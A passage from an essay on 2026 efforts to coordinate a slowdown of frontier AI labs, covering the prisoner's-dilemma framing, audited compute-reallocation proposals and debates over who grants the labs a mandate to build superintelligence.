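Roon could sign the petition without taking back everything he had written in 2024. It accepts that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But its signatories think companies and governments could choose the pace together, as Mowshowitz had said two years earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed, called the situation "a giant collective action problem" in *Import AI 467*.

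Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Protesters who marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's that month proposed a way out. According to Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), they wanted every major lab's chief executive to promise to pause if all the other major labs credibly did the same, so that no lab making the promise would have to stop alone.

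Doing this credibly is the difficult part. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The labs would then move computing power from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is most likely not enough. But the proposal would let each lab see whether its rivals were cheating.

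Political support came quickly. In a letter released in early September, state lawmakers urged the labs to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, even if that meant less growth. Three days later, Connor Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

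The public record since then supports Martin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models that fall, which doesn't look like slowing down. The releases don't prove bad faith, because a lab can release models quickly while slowing its research.

Amodei now favors pacing AI development but not pausing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among Amodei's proposals a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a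 long slowdown would probably require an international deal.

### Who gave the labs the right?

The Mandate of Heaven depended on virtue, but a lab can gain the AI version just by having the best model. A high benchmark score doesn't show whether a company should make decisions for everyone else.

Wang uses "mandate" to mean a responsibility rather than a lead. Her "mandate of AI" is the task of thinking through the fate of humanity as well as improving the models. She argues that in Silicon Valley the industry has taken on this task, and its leaders believe they define the future. In China, the state defines the future and decides what the AI companies' technology is for.

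Wang suggests an alternative to the idea that Chinese engineers are simply humbler, which is that an unwritten social contract leaves questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning to the state and the academic institutions it funds. When her group asked researchers about AGI, they kept giving the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. Wang thinks this was partly caution in front of Westerners who might write things down, so her evidence is a better guide to what Chinese researchers feel free to say than to what they privately think.

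She doesn't present the Chinese arrangement as more legitimate, and in her account nobody asks the public in either country. She ends with Xiongan, a planned city near Beijing with gleaming towers, few residents and no prominent AI company, to show what happens when official slogans drown out innovation.

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres argues that the leaders of the American labs predict AI may take everyone's job or even kill everyone, yet never asked anyone's permission to build it. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI planned to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The elections never happened, and OpenAI's board consists mostly of current and former executives.

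Torres goes further and says that the public would probably end the whole project if it could vote. The polling in the article doesn't show that. In a 2026 Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned, but people can worry about a technology without wanting to ban it. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week. Still, using a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to the creation of superintelligence, and people who have never used one would face the same risks.

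The labs' best answer is that they shouldn't be the ones to decide. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman wants government, through democratic processes, to control both the tools for pacing AI and the decision to use them. This is a stronger reply than pointing to the number of users, because no company can hold a world election, and elected governments are the closest existing thing to public consent, at least in countries that have them.

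But the labs keep building while they wait. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who also wants democratic control of the pace, points out that voters and lawmakers can't decide without information about how labs train their most advanced models and use them internally. The labs could publish much of that without waiting for a law.
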